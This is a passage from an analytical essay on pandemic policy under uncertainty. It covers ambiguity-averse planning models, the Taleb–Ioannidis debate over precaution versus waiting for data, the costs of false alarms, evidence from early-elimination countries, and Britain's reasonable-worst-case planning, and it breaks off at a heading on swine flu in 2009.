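If quarantine changes in a straight line between the points in the table, the neutral planner loses roughly 9 per cent of a year's output to quarantine and the averse planner roughly 20 per cent. Deaths also reduce output, because they permanently shrink the workforce. At the paper's discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the deaths prevented are worth 8 to 17 per cent of a year's output, compared with about 12 per cent lost to the additional quarantine. The output saved by the stricter policy therefore roughly offsets the output lost, even though the main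 analysis gives lives no value beyond the output they produce. The appendix describes how to add such a value, and Barnett and colleagues expect that doing so would strengthen their result.

The two models that gained the most weight both had an R0 of 4.5, an IFR of 2 per cent and a ζ of 0.35, and differed only in the economic cost of quarantine. The one with the higher cost gained only slightly more weight. Uncertainty about economic cost pushes the planner towards a shorter and milder quarantine, but fear of the disease outweighs this effect.

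Barnett and colleagues also treat doubt about whether quarantine works as a reason to use more of it. But when the parameters were known, their planner generally used more quarantine if it was more effective. In the two feared models, even quarantining everyone would leave the reproduction number at 4.5 × 0.65², or 1.9. The extra strictness may therefore come mainly from the fear of a high R0 and a high IFR. If so, the result is a better reply to people who wanted to wait because the disease might be mild than to de Blasio, who doubted that the measures would help.

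### What the result depends on

Barnett and colleagues attribute this result mainly to their model's treatment of deaths as permanent and economic damage as temporary. Their equation for productivity implies that about 63 per cent of the loss disappears within a month of the end of quarantine. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) lists several harms that last longer, including interrupted schooling, delayed medical care and long-term loss of income. If a large part of the economic damage were permanent, a planner who feared the worst would have to take it as seriously as a high death toll, and the case for stricter quarantine would weaken.

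The simulations also begin late, with 2 per cent of the population already infected and 3 per cent immune. In the United States, that would mean about 6.6 million current infections. The averse planner's immediate 25 per cent quarantine is therefore a response to an established epidemic, and does not show what the same planner would do about the first hundred cases, when Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb want governments to act. The planner's tilt towards bad models also grows with infections, so it is strongest after the best time for containment has passed.

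The planner also does not learn. Barnett and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that nobody can predict the course of an SIR epidemic well until it has nearly peaked, and they add that new variants bring new unknowns. But planners learn some things within weeks, such as how severe the disease is in different age groups, and a planner who expects better information can choose differently from one who does not.

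*Pandemic economics* (Gollier, 2020) considers a government that has already decided to suppress the virus. If the government knows how fast the virus will spread among people released from lockdown, its best policy is a constant rate of confinement until the virus is gone. If it does not know, the best initial rate is lower. The summary in Stockholm School of Economics' *Optimal dynamic confinement under uncertainty and learning* describes the intuition as elusive but the conclusion as apparently robust, and adds that some other kinds of learning clearly call for more suppression. Gollier considers only suppression strategies, so the analysis excludes an epidemic that runs out of control, the outcome Barnett and colleagues' planner fears most. Uncertainty about contagiousness can therefore favour more or less confinement, depending on which losses are still possible.

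The appendix tests planners who start with the wrong beliefs. One puts half of the prior weight on the mildest model. If this planner is neutral to ambiguity, quarantine peaks at around 45 per cent and ends after about 12 weeks, and almost 2 per cent of the population dies. If the planner is averse to ambiguity, quarantine starts near 20 per cent, peaks above 60 per cent and lasts about 20 weeks, with far fewer deaths. Aversion makes little difference to a planner who puts half of the weight on the most severe model, because that planner is already worried. It raises the peak from nearly 50 per cent to between 55 and 60, and quarantine ends just before week 20.

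Despite being overly pessimistic, this planner lifted restrictions about five weeks earlier than the averse planner with equal weights. But this is a mild test of excess pessimism, because by my reckoning of the weights, the pessimist's average estimate of R0 is about 3.7 when the true value is 3.0. In all of these simulations, the true disease has an R0 of 3 and kills about 1 per cent of the people it infects. They therefore don't show the harm from a false alarm, in which the planner locks down half the country for a virus no worse than influenza.

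### A tail outside the grid

The formula multiplies prior weights, so a model that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero however fearful the planner is. The choice of grid therefore matters more than the degree of aversion. Barnett and colleagues note that early estimates for Covid-19 ranged from 0.08 to 13 per cent for the fatality rate and from 1.5 to 12 for R0. They suggest 5 per cent as a reasonable worst case for the fatality rate, but their grid stops at 2 per cent.

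In the grid's worst outcome, almost 4 per cent of the population dies. Worldwide, that would be about 300 million deaths, more than twice Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate for the Black Death. But by the same figures, the Black Death killed around 35 per cent of the people then alive, a far larger share than in any outcome in the grid.

Adding a more extreme model is not a simple fix, because the planner may end up preparing almost entirely for that one scenario. Suppose a seventeenth model has a prior weight of one in a thousand and a V that is 10ξ lower than that of every other model. Its weight grows by a factor of about 22,000 relative to theirs, giving it 96 per cent of the total. Barnett and colleagues could raise ξ until the tilted weights were again hard to refute, as they did when they changed the priors, but this would also make the planner less cautious about the other 16 models.

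If deaths have a power-law tail and losses rise in proportion to deaths, exp(loss/ξ) grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the total is infinite for every value of ξ. The same happens with Corral's log-normal distribution. Capping deaths at the world population makes the total finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, as it did in Weitzman's theorem. This decision rule works for a short list of bad but plausible diseases, but not for the kind of tail that Cirillo and Taleb describe.

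*Optimising pandemic response through vaccination strategies using neural networks* uses a compartmental model with random fluctuations, fitted to Covid-19 data from the Australian state of Victoria, to find the vaccination rate that minimises government spending. This rate rises as the fluctuations get larger, so here too uncertainty favours a stronger response. But the paper deliberately excludes the tail, meaning diseases with a case fatality rate above roughly 10 to 20 per cent, for which it holds that governments should put saving lives ahead of controlling costs.

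### Reopening California

Nascimento de Lima and colleagues avoided weights by using robust decision making to compare 78 rules for tightening and relaxing restrictions in California during the vaccine rollout. Their compartmental model divides the population into five groups by age, chronic illness and essential work, and has six levels of restriction.

Each rule has a level of caution, which sets how quickly restrictions tighten as infections rise. At a level of 6, the strictest restrictions begin when about 0.08 per cent of people are infected, and at 24 they begin at about 0.02 per cent. California's actual threshold of seven daily cases per 100,000 people corresponds to a level of about 5. Some rules keep the level constant, and others lower it on a set date or as vaccination proceeds.

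The researchers ran every rule in 20,000 possible futures. They combined 100 sets of parameters that matched California's deaths in 2020 with 200 sets of assumptions about factors they could not estimate from the data, such as new variants, the duration of immunity and how well vaccines would prevent transmission. In each future they calculated every rule's regret, separately for deaths and for days under restrictions, and then compared the rules by the 75th percentile of regret.

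| Level of caution | Regret in deaths per 100,000 people | Regret in days under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 throughout | 0 | 252 |
| 24, lowered to 2.4 on 4 July 2021 | 9 | 213 |
| 12, lowered to 6 on 4 July 2021 | 6 | 240 |
| 6 throughout | 12 | 238 |
| 6, lowered to 3 on 10 March 2021 | 24 | 211 |
| 0.5 throughout | 93 | 73 |

Starting at 24 and relaxing sharply in July beat a constant level of 6 on both measures. Starting at 12 and relaxing to 6 halved the regret in deaths but added two days of restrictions. Apart from the strictest and the most relaxed, every constant rule did worse on both measures than some rule that changed over time. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues attribute this to vaccination, which reached the most vulnerable people first, making the average infection less deadly and a fixed case threshold stricter than necessary.

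This method's main strength is that it finds bad policies without anyone having to decide how many days of restrictions a life is worth. It is less cautious than it sounds, because the 75th percentile does not reflect how bad the worst quarter of futures get, which is what a tail-focused planner cares about most. The researchers report that using other percentiles changed the ranking of rules but not the finding about constant thresholds. All 20,000 futures also involve a disease that California had already observed for nine months, so its lethality was far better known than a new pathogen's would be.

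### When the worst case is a long lockdown

The stricter policy is not always the more cautious choice. Doyle, Cumming and colleagues (2024), in *When should lockdown be implemented?*, modelled a disease with an R0 of 3 in a population of one million. A partial lockdown cuts transmission by 40 per cent, leaving a reproduction number of 1.8, and a full lockdown cuts it by 70 per cent, leaving 0.9. They compared four strategies that move between these states according to the number of people in hospital. The strictest, which they call suppression, imposes a full lockdown at 200 patients, while two of the others wait for 500.

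The uncertainty in their study is about when the vaccine will arrive and how many people it will protect. With fairly optimistic assumptions about both, and a middling weight on health relative to the cost of restrictions, suppression had the lowest average cost. It did less well when they ranked the strategies by the 95th percentile of cost. If the vaccine comes late, suppression means years of restrictions with little reduction in hospital admissions.

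Barnett and colleagues' planner cannot fear a long wait for a vaccine, because their model treats the chance of a vaccine arriving as fixed and known. Doyle and colleagues fix the severity of the disease, so their planner cannot fear an unexpectedly lethal virus. Each result follows partly from what the modellers chose to leave uncertain. A planner in the first weeks of a new epidemic faces both dangers, and a combined model would have to weigh a small chance of a very lethal virus against a possibly larger chance of a long wait for a vaccine.

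Other modellers include tail risk in the objective they minimise. *COVID-19* (2021), on ventilator allocation, minimises a combination of expected cost and expected shortfall, with a coefficient that sets how much weight the bad scenarios get. Because decisions are made in stages, it applies this measure at each stage, so that a plan that looked best at the outset does not look wrong later merely because time has passed.

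In a pandemic example, *A Unifying Modeling Abstraction for Infinite-Dimensional Optimization* (2021) applies expected shortfall to time rather than to the worst epidemics. The model has uncertain parameters, but the objective concerns the days when isolation is strictest. Depending on one setting, it minimises the average level of isolation, the peak level or something in between. A planner who used it would aim to avoid the harshest weeks of lockdown rather than the deadliest scenarios.

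The simplest way to add caution is to run an ordinary model with pessimistic parameters. *Optimal Mitigation of SIR Epidemics Under Model Uncertainty* (She, Sundaram and Paré, 2022) studies a government that uses testing and isolation to keep infections below a limit with as few tests as possible. If the government deliberately overestimates the epidemic, it flattens the curve effectively but needs more tests and more time than the optimal policy would. That may be acceptable for tests, but the same margin of safety would be much more burdensome with lockdowns.

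### Policies that tolerate errors

In some models, a small change in beliefs about severity can change the best policy from doing nothing to strong control. In *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions*, Müller, Sartori and colleagues (2026) minimised the cost of measures plus the cost of infections, with the cost of infections multiplied by a severity factor. Immunity wanes in their model, so the disease becomes endemic. For their parameters, the best policy is to do nothing when the severity factor is below 4.4 and to hold the reproduction number at about 1 when it is above 4.4. They proved that intermediate levels of mitigation are never best if infection costs grow no faster than infections and the cost of measures rises steeply enough. A limit on hospital capacity can make an intermediate level worthwhile.

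Averaging over scenarios can change the model's recommendation more than one might expect. The cost of infections is proportional to the severity, a, so a planner who is unsure of a and cannot learn more should act on its average. Suppose a is 1 with a probability of 97 per cent and 200 with a probability of 3 per cent. The model recommends no measures at the most likely value, but strict ones at the average, which is about 7. If the average is infinite, the model always recommends strict measures.

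Morris and Rossine (2021) found that small errors in the timing of an optimal intervention greatly increase the peak of an SIR epidemic, and concluded that a robust intervention must be strong, early and ideally sustained. The averse planner behaves similarly, but Morris and Rossine's conclusion requires no assumption about attitudes to risk, only that governments never get the timing exactly right.

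Planners can also adjust as they go. *Integrating macroeconomic and public health impacts in social planning policies* compares schedules calculated in advance with a feedback rule that steers the reproduction number towards a target. When the assumed disease parameters were wrong, the advance schedules did much worse and the feedback rule far outperformed them. When the parameters were right, the rule was still close to the best possible. The rule depends on timely estimates of the reproduction number, which are least reliable in the first weeks, when superspreading can distort the growth rate and testing has barely begun.

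## Should governments act hard before they know how bad an outbreak is?

In the first weeks of an outbreak, governments have good reason to take cheap and reversible measures, such as quarantining travellers, before they know how dangerous the pathogen is. The case for starting with a lockdown is much weaker. Taleb and two co-authors called for immediate action in January 2020 because the worst outcome might be irreversible. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford University, accepted emergency measures in March 2020 but warned that prolonging them without better data could do more harm than the virus.

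### The precautionary case

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb published their note on 26 January 2020, when China had already restricted travel for tens of millions of people and other countries were finding cases. The note applied a principle that Taleb had worked out earlier for genetically modified crops. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that anyone who proposes an action that might severely harm the whole public must first show that it is safe. They call their version "non-naive" because it covers only a narrow class of risks.

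Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that a local outbreak can become a global problem because infections multiply from person to person and travel carries them between countries. Some losses are also permanent, such as a gambler losing all his money or a species going extinct, and they call such losses ruin. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end. If the probability of ruin is p each time, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In their example, p is one in ten thousand, so the probability of ruin is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures and 63 per cent after 10,000.

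They treat ruin as an infinite loss because the harm is permanent. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply. Norman and colleagues add that limiting mobility will "cost something" in the short term, but failing to do so "will eventually cost everything", in this outbreak or a later one.

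A government that restricts its citizens normally has to justify doing so. In their later paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reverse this burden of proof when survival is at stake. They require "evidence of no harm", so the people who want to wait have to show that waiting is safe.

Norman and colleagues also claim that early estimates tend to be too low, because an average R0 misses rare superspreaders and deaths lag behind cases. Both effects are real, but missed mild infections inflate estimates of the fatality rate, and outbreaks that survive tend to start fast, which inflates estimates of growth. Nobody can know in advance which errors will be larger. The weaker claim that uncertainty about growth raises the expected loss is sound.

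Taleb, Read and colleagues limit the precautionary principle to risks that are both systemic and fat-tailed. They exclude small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents stay local, and they exclude vaccination. They also warn that government intervention against a threat can create new systemic risks. They prefer barriers that stop a shock from spreading, or removing whatever causes the danger. Border quarantine fits this advice well. A national lockdown also separates people, but it is a huge intervention in a tightly connected economy, the kind of action they distrust.

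Taleb and colleagues give priority to preventing superspreading events, quarantining travellers from far away, and cheap steps such as face masks. They describe lockdowns as a consequence of failing to do this early. Lockdowns can help briefly when uncertainty is greatest, they write, but may cause lasting damage and restrict personal freedom too much. They point out that economies once absorbed the cost of routine quarantine. In the 1830s, ordinary travellers to Ioannina, then in the Ottoman Empire, had to wait nine days and merchants fifteen, even when no particular disease was a threat.

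### What the ruin argument can support

A pandemic does not necessarily cause ruin. The Black Death killed roughly a third of the people alive, by Cirillo and Taleb's figures, and humanity recovered. A new pathogen may have a tiny probability of ending civilisation, but most of the danger is from enormous but finite losses, which planners can compare with the cost of preventing them.

The claim that ruin becomes certain also depends on the risk not falling over time. Suppose the annual probability of ruin is one in ten thousand, or about 1 per cent per century. If better vaccines and surveillance halved the risk every century, the total over all future centuries would be only about 2 per cent. Norman and colleagues expect the risk to rise because people travel more. Nobody has measured it well enough to know whether it is rising or falling.

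As with Weitzman's theorem, treating ruin as an infinite loss doesn't help a planner choose a policy, because even the strictest lockdown leaves some probability of ruin. The planner still has to compare how much each option lowers that probability and how much harm it does.

Governments have reason to act quickly even when an outbreak poses no risk of ruin. At a growth rate of 0.14 per day, a two-week delay multiplies infections by about seven. Contact tracers who could have handled 100 cases then face 700, and a government that could have contained the outbreak with targeted measures may have only drastic ones left.

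### Ioannidis's case for better data

In *A fiasco in the making*, published on the medical news site STAT on 17 March, Ioannidis (2020) objected that governments were making decisions with almost no reliable data. He wrote that countries might be undercounting infections by a factor of three or of 300. He called the World Health Organization's reported fatality rate of 3.4 per cent "meaningless" because doctors mostly tested people who were severely ill. His best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which nearly everyone had been tested and seven of about 700 infected people had died. Adjusting for the passengers' age, he estimated a rate of 0.125 per cent for the American population, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 1 per cent.

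At the bottom of that range, Covid-19 would be less deadly than seasonal influenza, and a worldwide lockdown might be "totally irrational". Ioannidis compared such a lockdown to an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat. In one scenario in the article, 1 per cent of Americans caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those infected died, causing about 10,000 deaths. Another scenario, which Ioannidis did not endorse, had more than 40 million deaths worldwide. He recommended that governments repeatedly test random samples of the population to narrow the range.

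Lethality was uncertain, but the assumption that only 1 per cent of Americans would be infected had no basis in data. In the SIR model, an unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 2.4 infects about 88 per cent of a population. At the same 0.3 per cent fatality rate, about 870,000 Americans would die. Even a rate of 0.05 per cent gives 145,000 deaths, about three to seven times the 22,000 to 55,000 influenza deaths that Ioannidis cited for that season. The SIR model overstates the final size when people differ in their contacts or become more careful. Still, a virus with a low fatality rate can kill a great many people if nobody is immune to it.

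Ioannidis also worried that the measures themselves might do harm. School closures could backfire if children mixed elsewhere or spent more time with their grandparents. Lockdowns lasting months or years might lead to financial crisis, civil strife or war. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) later gave examples of precautions that had already gone wrong. Hospitals that expected a flood of Covid-19 patients postponed cancer treatment. Warnings that wards would be overwhelmed kept people with heart attacks at home. Some American states sent infected patients to nursing homes to free hospital beds, which exposed the people most likely to die of the virus.

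The empty wards are weak evidence that the preparations were unnecessary, because restrictions had by then reduced infections. The nursing-home transfers are better evidence for the argument, because officials planning for one worst case, a shortage of beds, made another more likely, outbreaks in nursing homes.

### The exchange in the *International Journal of Forecasting*

The two sides then answered each other directly. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), they first wrote blog posts for simultaneous publication and then longer papers for the journal.

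Ioannidis and two co-authors found that in 17 of 24 badly hit places, the daily risk of dying of Covid-19 for someone under 65 was about the same as the risk of dying while driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues objected to this comparison because car accidents are not contagious. An infected person can infect others, so a small risk to one person can accompany a large risk to the country.

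Ioannidis wrote in March that 68 Americans had died and asked whether a rise to 680, 6,800 or 68,000 was realistic or "bad science fiction". By 23 June, despite the restrictions, about 116,400 Americans had died, more than road crashes kill in the country in a year.

The dispute about waiting was partly a misunderstanding. Taleb and colleagues accused Ioannidis of the "delay fallacy", the idea that we should decide nothing now because we will know more later, and compared it to putting on a seat belt after the accident. Ioannidis and colleagues called this a distortion. They wrote that an immediate lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths were possible, and cited interviews from March in which Ioannidis had said so. His STAT article is less clear. It says short-term lockdowns may be "bearable", but most of it is about the danger of acting without data.

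Ioannidis and colleagues thought the seat-belt comparison applied to hand washing and masks, which impose little burden. They argued that a prolonged lockdown is more like a ban on commuting, and that buying fire insurance makes no sense if the premium exceeds the value of the house. They also asked which worst case planners should prepare for, since one can always imagine a less likely and more terrible one. Taleb and colleagues had no precise answer, but the question is less pressing for the low-burden measures they preferred, because planners can use these without knowing exactly how unlikely the danger is.

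The main disagreement is over what governments should do once data arrive. Taleb and colleagues write that the scale of a pandemic may change as knowledge improves but its tail properties "will remain invariant". Ioannidis and colleagues want governments to drop extreme forecasts when solid evidence contradicts them, and here they have the better argument. Once studies show that a virus kills at most 1 per cent of the people it infects, an epidemic that reaches 88 per cent of a world population of 7.7 billion can kill at most about 68 million people. That is terrible, but the billions of deaths in the far tail are no longer possible unless the virus mutates. The possibility of mutation, which Taleb and colleagues mention, is a good reason to keep monitoring the virus but a poor reason to keep every restriction.

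The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the two blog posts in his own post, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts are nearly useless and added that forecasting a whole distribution is "really hard". He also pointed out that Ioannidis had estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season, and had not mentioned this when criticising other people's forecasts. Ioannidis and colleagues added a frank account of the error to their paper, blaming missing data from nursing homes among other things. The error confirms that the data were poor and shows why poor data are a weak reason for reassurance.

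### The cost of false alarms

Most new outbreaks stop without drastic action, so a government that responds drastically to every one will mostly be responding to false alarms. Ioannidis and colleagues expect the number of alarms to grow as detection improves. They speak of "epidemic incidentalomas", after the harmless growths that doctors find by chance when scanning for something else. Taleb, Read and colleagues similarly warn against treating a local harm as ruin, which they compare to dangerous surgery on a benign tumour.

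The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of each response. Let L be the loss from a pandemic, e the probability that an early response stops it, C the cost of responding and p the share of alarms that are real. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile on average if p × e × L exceeds C, so the break-even share of real alarms is C/(eL).

The Covid-19 pandemic is a reasonable guide to L. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of $13.8 trillion in economic losses through 2024 and 27.3 million excess deaths by June 2024. If each death counts as a loss of $1 million, a tenth of the figure American regulators use, L is about $41 trillion. The costs and success rates in the table are invented.

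| Response to every alarm | Cost per alarm | Chance of stopping a pandemic | Break-even share of real alarms | Break-even, economic losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller quarantine and limits on large gatherings | $50 billion | 20% | 0.6% (1 in 160) | 1.8% (1 in 55) |
| Worldwide lockdown for a month | $2 trillion | 40% | 12% (1 in 8) | 36% (1 in 3) |

These shares, combined with the frequency of pandemics, show how often each response would be worth using. *Covid-19 Inquiry*, a March 2026 briefing by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, cites modelling that puts the chance of a pandemic on Covid-19's scale at about 20 per cent per decade, or roughly one every 45 years. At that rate, the world could use the cheaper response more than three times a year and still find it worth the cost, or about once a year if only economic losses count. It could use the lockdown about once every five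 or six years. A response that stops a pandemic only 2 per cent of the time would have to cost a tenth as much to be worth using equally often.

Waiting briefly can prevent some false alarms. A chain of infection that starts from a single case often dies out, but ten independent chains rarely all do, so a cluster of that size is a much better reason to act than a single case. However, case counts do not measure severity, so a mild virus that spreads well would still trigger a response. This would be the most expensive kind of false alarm, because a government might keep its measures in place for months before learning that they were unnecessary.

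### From past pandemics to a new cluster

Cirillo and Taleb's list cannot give the probability that a new cluster will become a catastrophe, because every epidemic on it had already killed more than 1,000 people. Ioannidis and colleagues call this an "astounding selection bias". They suggest that thousands of unrecorded outbreaks may have killed that many people, and note that the first epidemic on the list from sub-Saharan Africa is HIV, dated to 1920. Taleb and colleagues answer that extreme value theory deliberately studies the largest events. They also drew random sets of 30 epidemics from the list and obtained similar tail exponents each time. Like the earlier deletion tests, this cannot show what the list leaves out.

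The two sides are answering different questions. If the true number of epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths was 7,200 instead of 72, the chance that such an epidemic would go on to kill 100 million people would fall from 1 in 72 to 1 in 7,200, but the Black Death would still have happened once. The unrecorded epidemics hardly affect how often giant ones occur, which a government needs to know to decide how much to spend on preparedness. They matter a great deal to a health minister who has just heard of a new cluster and wants to know how likely it is to become a giant epidemic.

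That minister also has to allow for clusters that never reach 1,000 deaths. If one cluster in 100 reaches 1,000 and, under Cirillo and Taleb's power law, 6.7 per cent of those go on to kill 10 million people, a new cluster has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of killing 10 million.

The best reply is that when Norman and colleagues wrote, the virus had already reached many countries despite China's restrictions, which ruled out most of the ways an outbreak can die out early. Their advice suits an outbreak at that stage much better than it suits every unexplained case of pneumonia. A pandemic becomes more likely as an outbreak passes each milestone, such as sustained transmission or spread to a second country, and a government can tie stronger measures to each one.

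### Choosing measures without knowing the parameters

A tail exponent does not show which measure would work. Norman and colleagues reply that a planner can slow a pathogen without knowing much about it, because reducing contact between places will hinder any contagious disease. They call temporarily reducing connectivity the only approach robust to errors about the pathogen's properties.

They are right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the parameters. Suppose infections grow at 0.14 per day and border quarantine stops 90 per cent of infected arrivals. The epidemic then starts with a tenth as many cases and takes ln(10)/0.14, or about 16 days, to catch up. Stopping 99 per cent delays it by about 33 days. If infections grow at 0.2 per day, the delays are only about 12 and 23 days.

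Quarantine can do much more when infected arrivals are rare. If each one has a 23 per cent chance of starting a lasting outbreak, as in the simulations by Althouse and colleagues, ten arrivals have about a 93 per cent chance of starting at least one. A country that blocks nine of ten infected travellers might therefore escape an outbreak, while a country that receives hundreds will only delay it briefly. A planner needs a transmission model to tell which of these situations applies. Taleb and colleagues note that even a short delay has value, because doctors learn how to treat the disease in the meantime.

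Studies of border closures in the Covid-19 pandemic only partly support this. Boyd and colleagues cite an analysis of 166 countries which found that total closures temporarily slowed transmission. They also cite a study that found no evidence in favour of closures but did find a strong link between national lockdowns and reduced spread.

### Harms on both sides

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, rejects its strong version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because "it leads in no directions at all". He argues that regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a rule against creating risks would forbid both.

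Taleb, Read and colleagues answer that the objection that precaution leads to paralysis confuses local harm with ruin. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause everyone else to do the same, so their principle does not prevent anyone from crossing the road. This answer works for ordinary risks, but some harms of severe pandemic measures can spread. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, and they fear a resurgence of measles where vaccination stops. Both diseases are contagious, so those losses multiply too. Ioannidis also feared that the measures could lead to war, and Cirillo and Taleb have found that deaths in war have an extremely fat tail. If we should judge a virus by its worst cases, we should judge a lockdown the same way.

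There are two good replies to the objection that strict measures do too much harm. First, an uncontrolled epidemic causes many of the same harms. Taleb and colleagues point out that overcrowded hospitals in Lombardy and New York displaced other patients, and that restaurant attendance fell sharply in Sweden, which did not impose a lockdown. Comparing life under a measure with normal life therefore overstates the harm the measure adds. Second, a government can end a lockdown after a few weeks if the virus proves mild, but it cannot undo a virus's spread around the world.

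The second reply holds only if governments end their lockdowns. Godfrey-Smith argued in *Covid Heterodoxy in Three Layers* (March 2021) that lockdowns in rich democracies had become a trap, although brief ones might still do some good. Taleb and Bar-Yam, in a comparison the New Statesman discussed, argued that governments should treat a pandemic as people treat an avalanche, by getting out of its way instead of studying it. This comparison has the same weakness, because an avalanche is over in minutes while a virus can circulate for years.

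Sunstein's view of Covid-19 shows that the case for strong measures did not depend on the precautionary principle. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls planning for the worst case a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under a few conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful* (2020), Sunstein used ordinary cost-benefit analysis to defend expensive precautions. The column cites an estimate by Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam that moderate distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $17 trillion, or more than $8 trillion after adjusting for the victims' ages. Another team estimated that stricter distancing would have a net benefit of about $5 trillion, but that this benefit would disappear if the economy recovered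 very slowly.

These calculations needed a projection of deaths, which existed by late March but not in January. Cost-benefit analysis could justify distancing in late March, but it was much less useful in the weeks when Norman and colleagues wanted to stop travellers.

### What happened where governments acted early

Several places that closed their borders or suppressed the virus early in 2020 had very low death rates. Boyd and colleagues examined 193 countries and territories and identified five with an explicit strategy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. They measured excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, adjusted for age.

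| Group | Number | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit exclusion or elimination | 5 | −2.1 |
| All others | 188 | 166.5 |
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 |
| Non-islands | 145 | 194.3 |

The first two groups differ by 169 deaths per 100,000, but the study counts four of the five as islands. The gap shrinks to about 67 when the comparison is with the average island. Geography may therefore explain more than half of the apparent benefit. However, some other islands also closed their borders quickly, so this comparison may understate the policy's effect.

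Islands that kept their borders closed for longer also had lower excess mortality, with a correlation of −0.62, but there was no such relationship elsewhere. Countries with land borders were just as willing to close them, with about 83 per cent of non-islands and 81 per cent of islands reaching the strictest level of border control at some point. The relationship on islands weakened when Boyd and colleagues adjusted for government corruption, so some of the benefit probably came from competent government.

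The choice of the five eliminators is another problem. Earlier studies had also counted Iceland, Japan or South Korea, but Boyd and colleagues left them out because they judged that those governments had not pursued elimination. Their reasons are plausible, but they made the choice after the results were known, and with only five cases each inclusion or exclusion matters. The data also end in 2021, before China abandoned its strategy and a large wave of infections followed. Baker and colleagues report that New Zealand and Australia sustained low excess mortality through 2024. Three of the briefing's four authors, including Baker, also worked on the study of 193 jurisdictions, and they favour elimination.

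Border restrictions had no consistent relationship with economic growth. This suggests that early action does not necessarily ruin an economy, though a comparison of such different countries could easily miss a moderate cost.

Taiwan is the best example of what Taleb and colleagues recommend. It quarantined travellers, screened early, traced contacts and distributed masks on a large scale, and it had few outbreaks and needed no lockdown. New Zealand and Australia also relied on border quarantine, but quarantine failed several times, and both used lockdowns to stamp out the outbreaks. Boyd and colleagues distinguish such a lockdown, which can end when transmission stops, from one that only flattens the curve and may have to continue or return. A country with few entry points can use a lockdown to stop transmission much more easily than a densely connected one.

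The evidence on lockdowns in general is more contested. An essay in The New Atlantis cites the economist Douglas Allen, who reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that lockdowns had "at best, a marginal effect" on Covid-19 deaths. Most of the world's lockdowns were attempts to slow an epidemic that was already widespread, so his conclusion is not strong evidence against early elimination. It fits the view that a government that misses the early stage will get much less benefit for what it spends.

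New Zealand's experience also shows how early success can become the trap that Godfrey-Smith described. *Phase Two* (2026), from the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, found that elimination saved many lives and that the country spent less time in lockdown than many others. RNZ (2026), the national broadcaster, reported that the commissioners also found the country poorly prepared. Decision-makers would have benefited from more specific evidence about what each measure achieved.

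New Zealand found it harder to leave its elimination strategy than to adopt it. Auckland spent more than six months in lockdown, according to the government statement in Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*. The commissioners concluded that a more structured review in late 2021 could have helped the government recognize sooner that circumstances had changed. They recommend that governments describe elimination as temporary from the start, and that a law or an independent board require them to reconsider it at regular intervals.

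## How did worst-case planning work in Britain in 2009 and 2020?

British officials plan for pandemics around one pessimistic scenario, called the reasonable worst case. In 2009 the scenario for swine flu was more than a hundred times deadlier than the real pandemic, but the mistake did limited harm. In 2020 the scenario for Covid-19 was a sensible estimate of what an unchecked epidemic would do, but relying on it led scientific advisers to argue until 16 March against suppressing the virus.

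### What a reasonable worst case is

A reasonable worst-case scenario is a set of figures that hospitals, councils and emergency services use to plan for how many people might fall ill, need hospital care and die. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel that advises British ministers in a crisis, defined it for a parliamentary committee in 2010 as "the worst that might realistically happen". It is not a prediction, and SAGE expected most pandemics to be milder. The definition deliberately excludes outcomes that are possible in theory but too unlikely to justify the resources needed to prepare for them.

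Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, gives two reasons to plan for the reasonable worst case. The practical reason is that a country ready for it should also be ready for anything milder. The ethical reason is that avoiding the worst outcomes should come first when nobody knows the probabilities. SAGE's definition includes only the practical reason, but Birch argues that the ethical one also influenced SAGE's advice in 2020.

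The method focuses planning on the tail but excludes its most extreme outcomes. Under the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), planners had to allow for up to half the population falling ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those people dying. In a population of 60 million, that is 750,000 deaths, or 1.25 per cent. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Black Death killed a share of humanity nearly 30 times as large. Officials based the British scenario on twentieth-century influenza, so it could not cover a pathogen unlike anything in that record. As with maximin, the plan depends on which scenarios the planner considers realistic enough to include.

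### Swine flu in 2009

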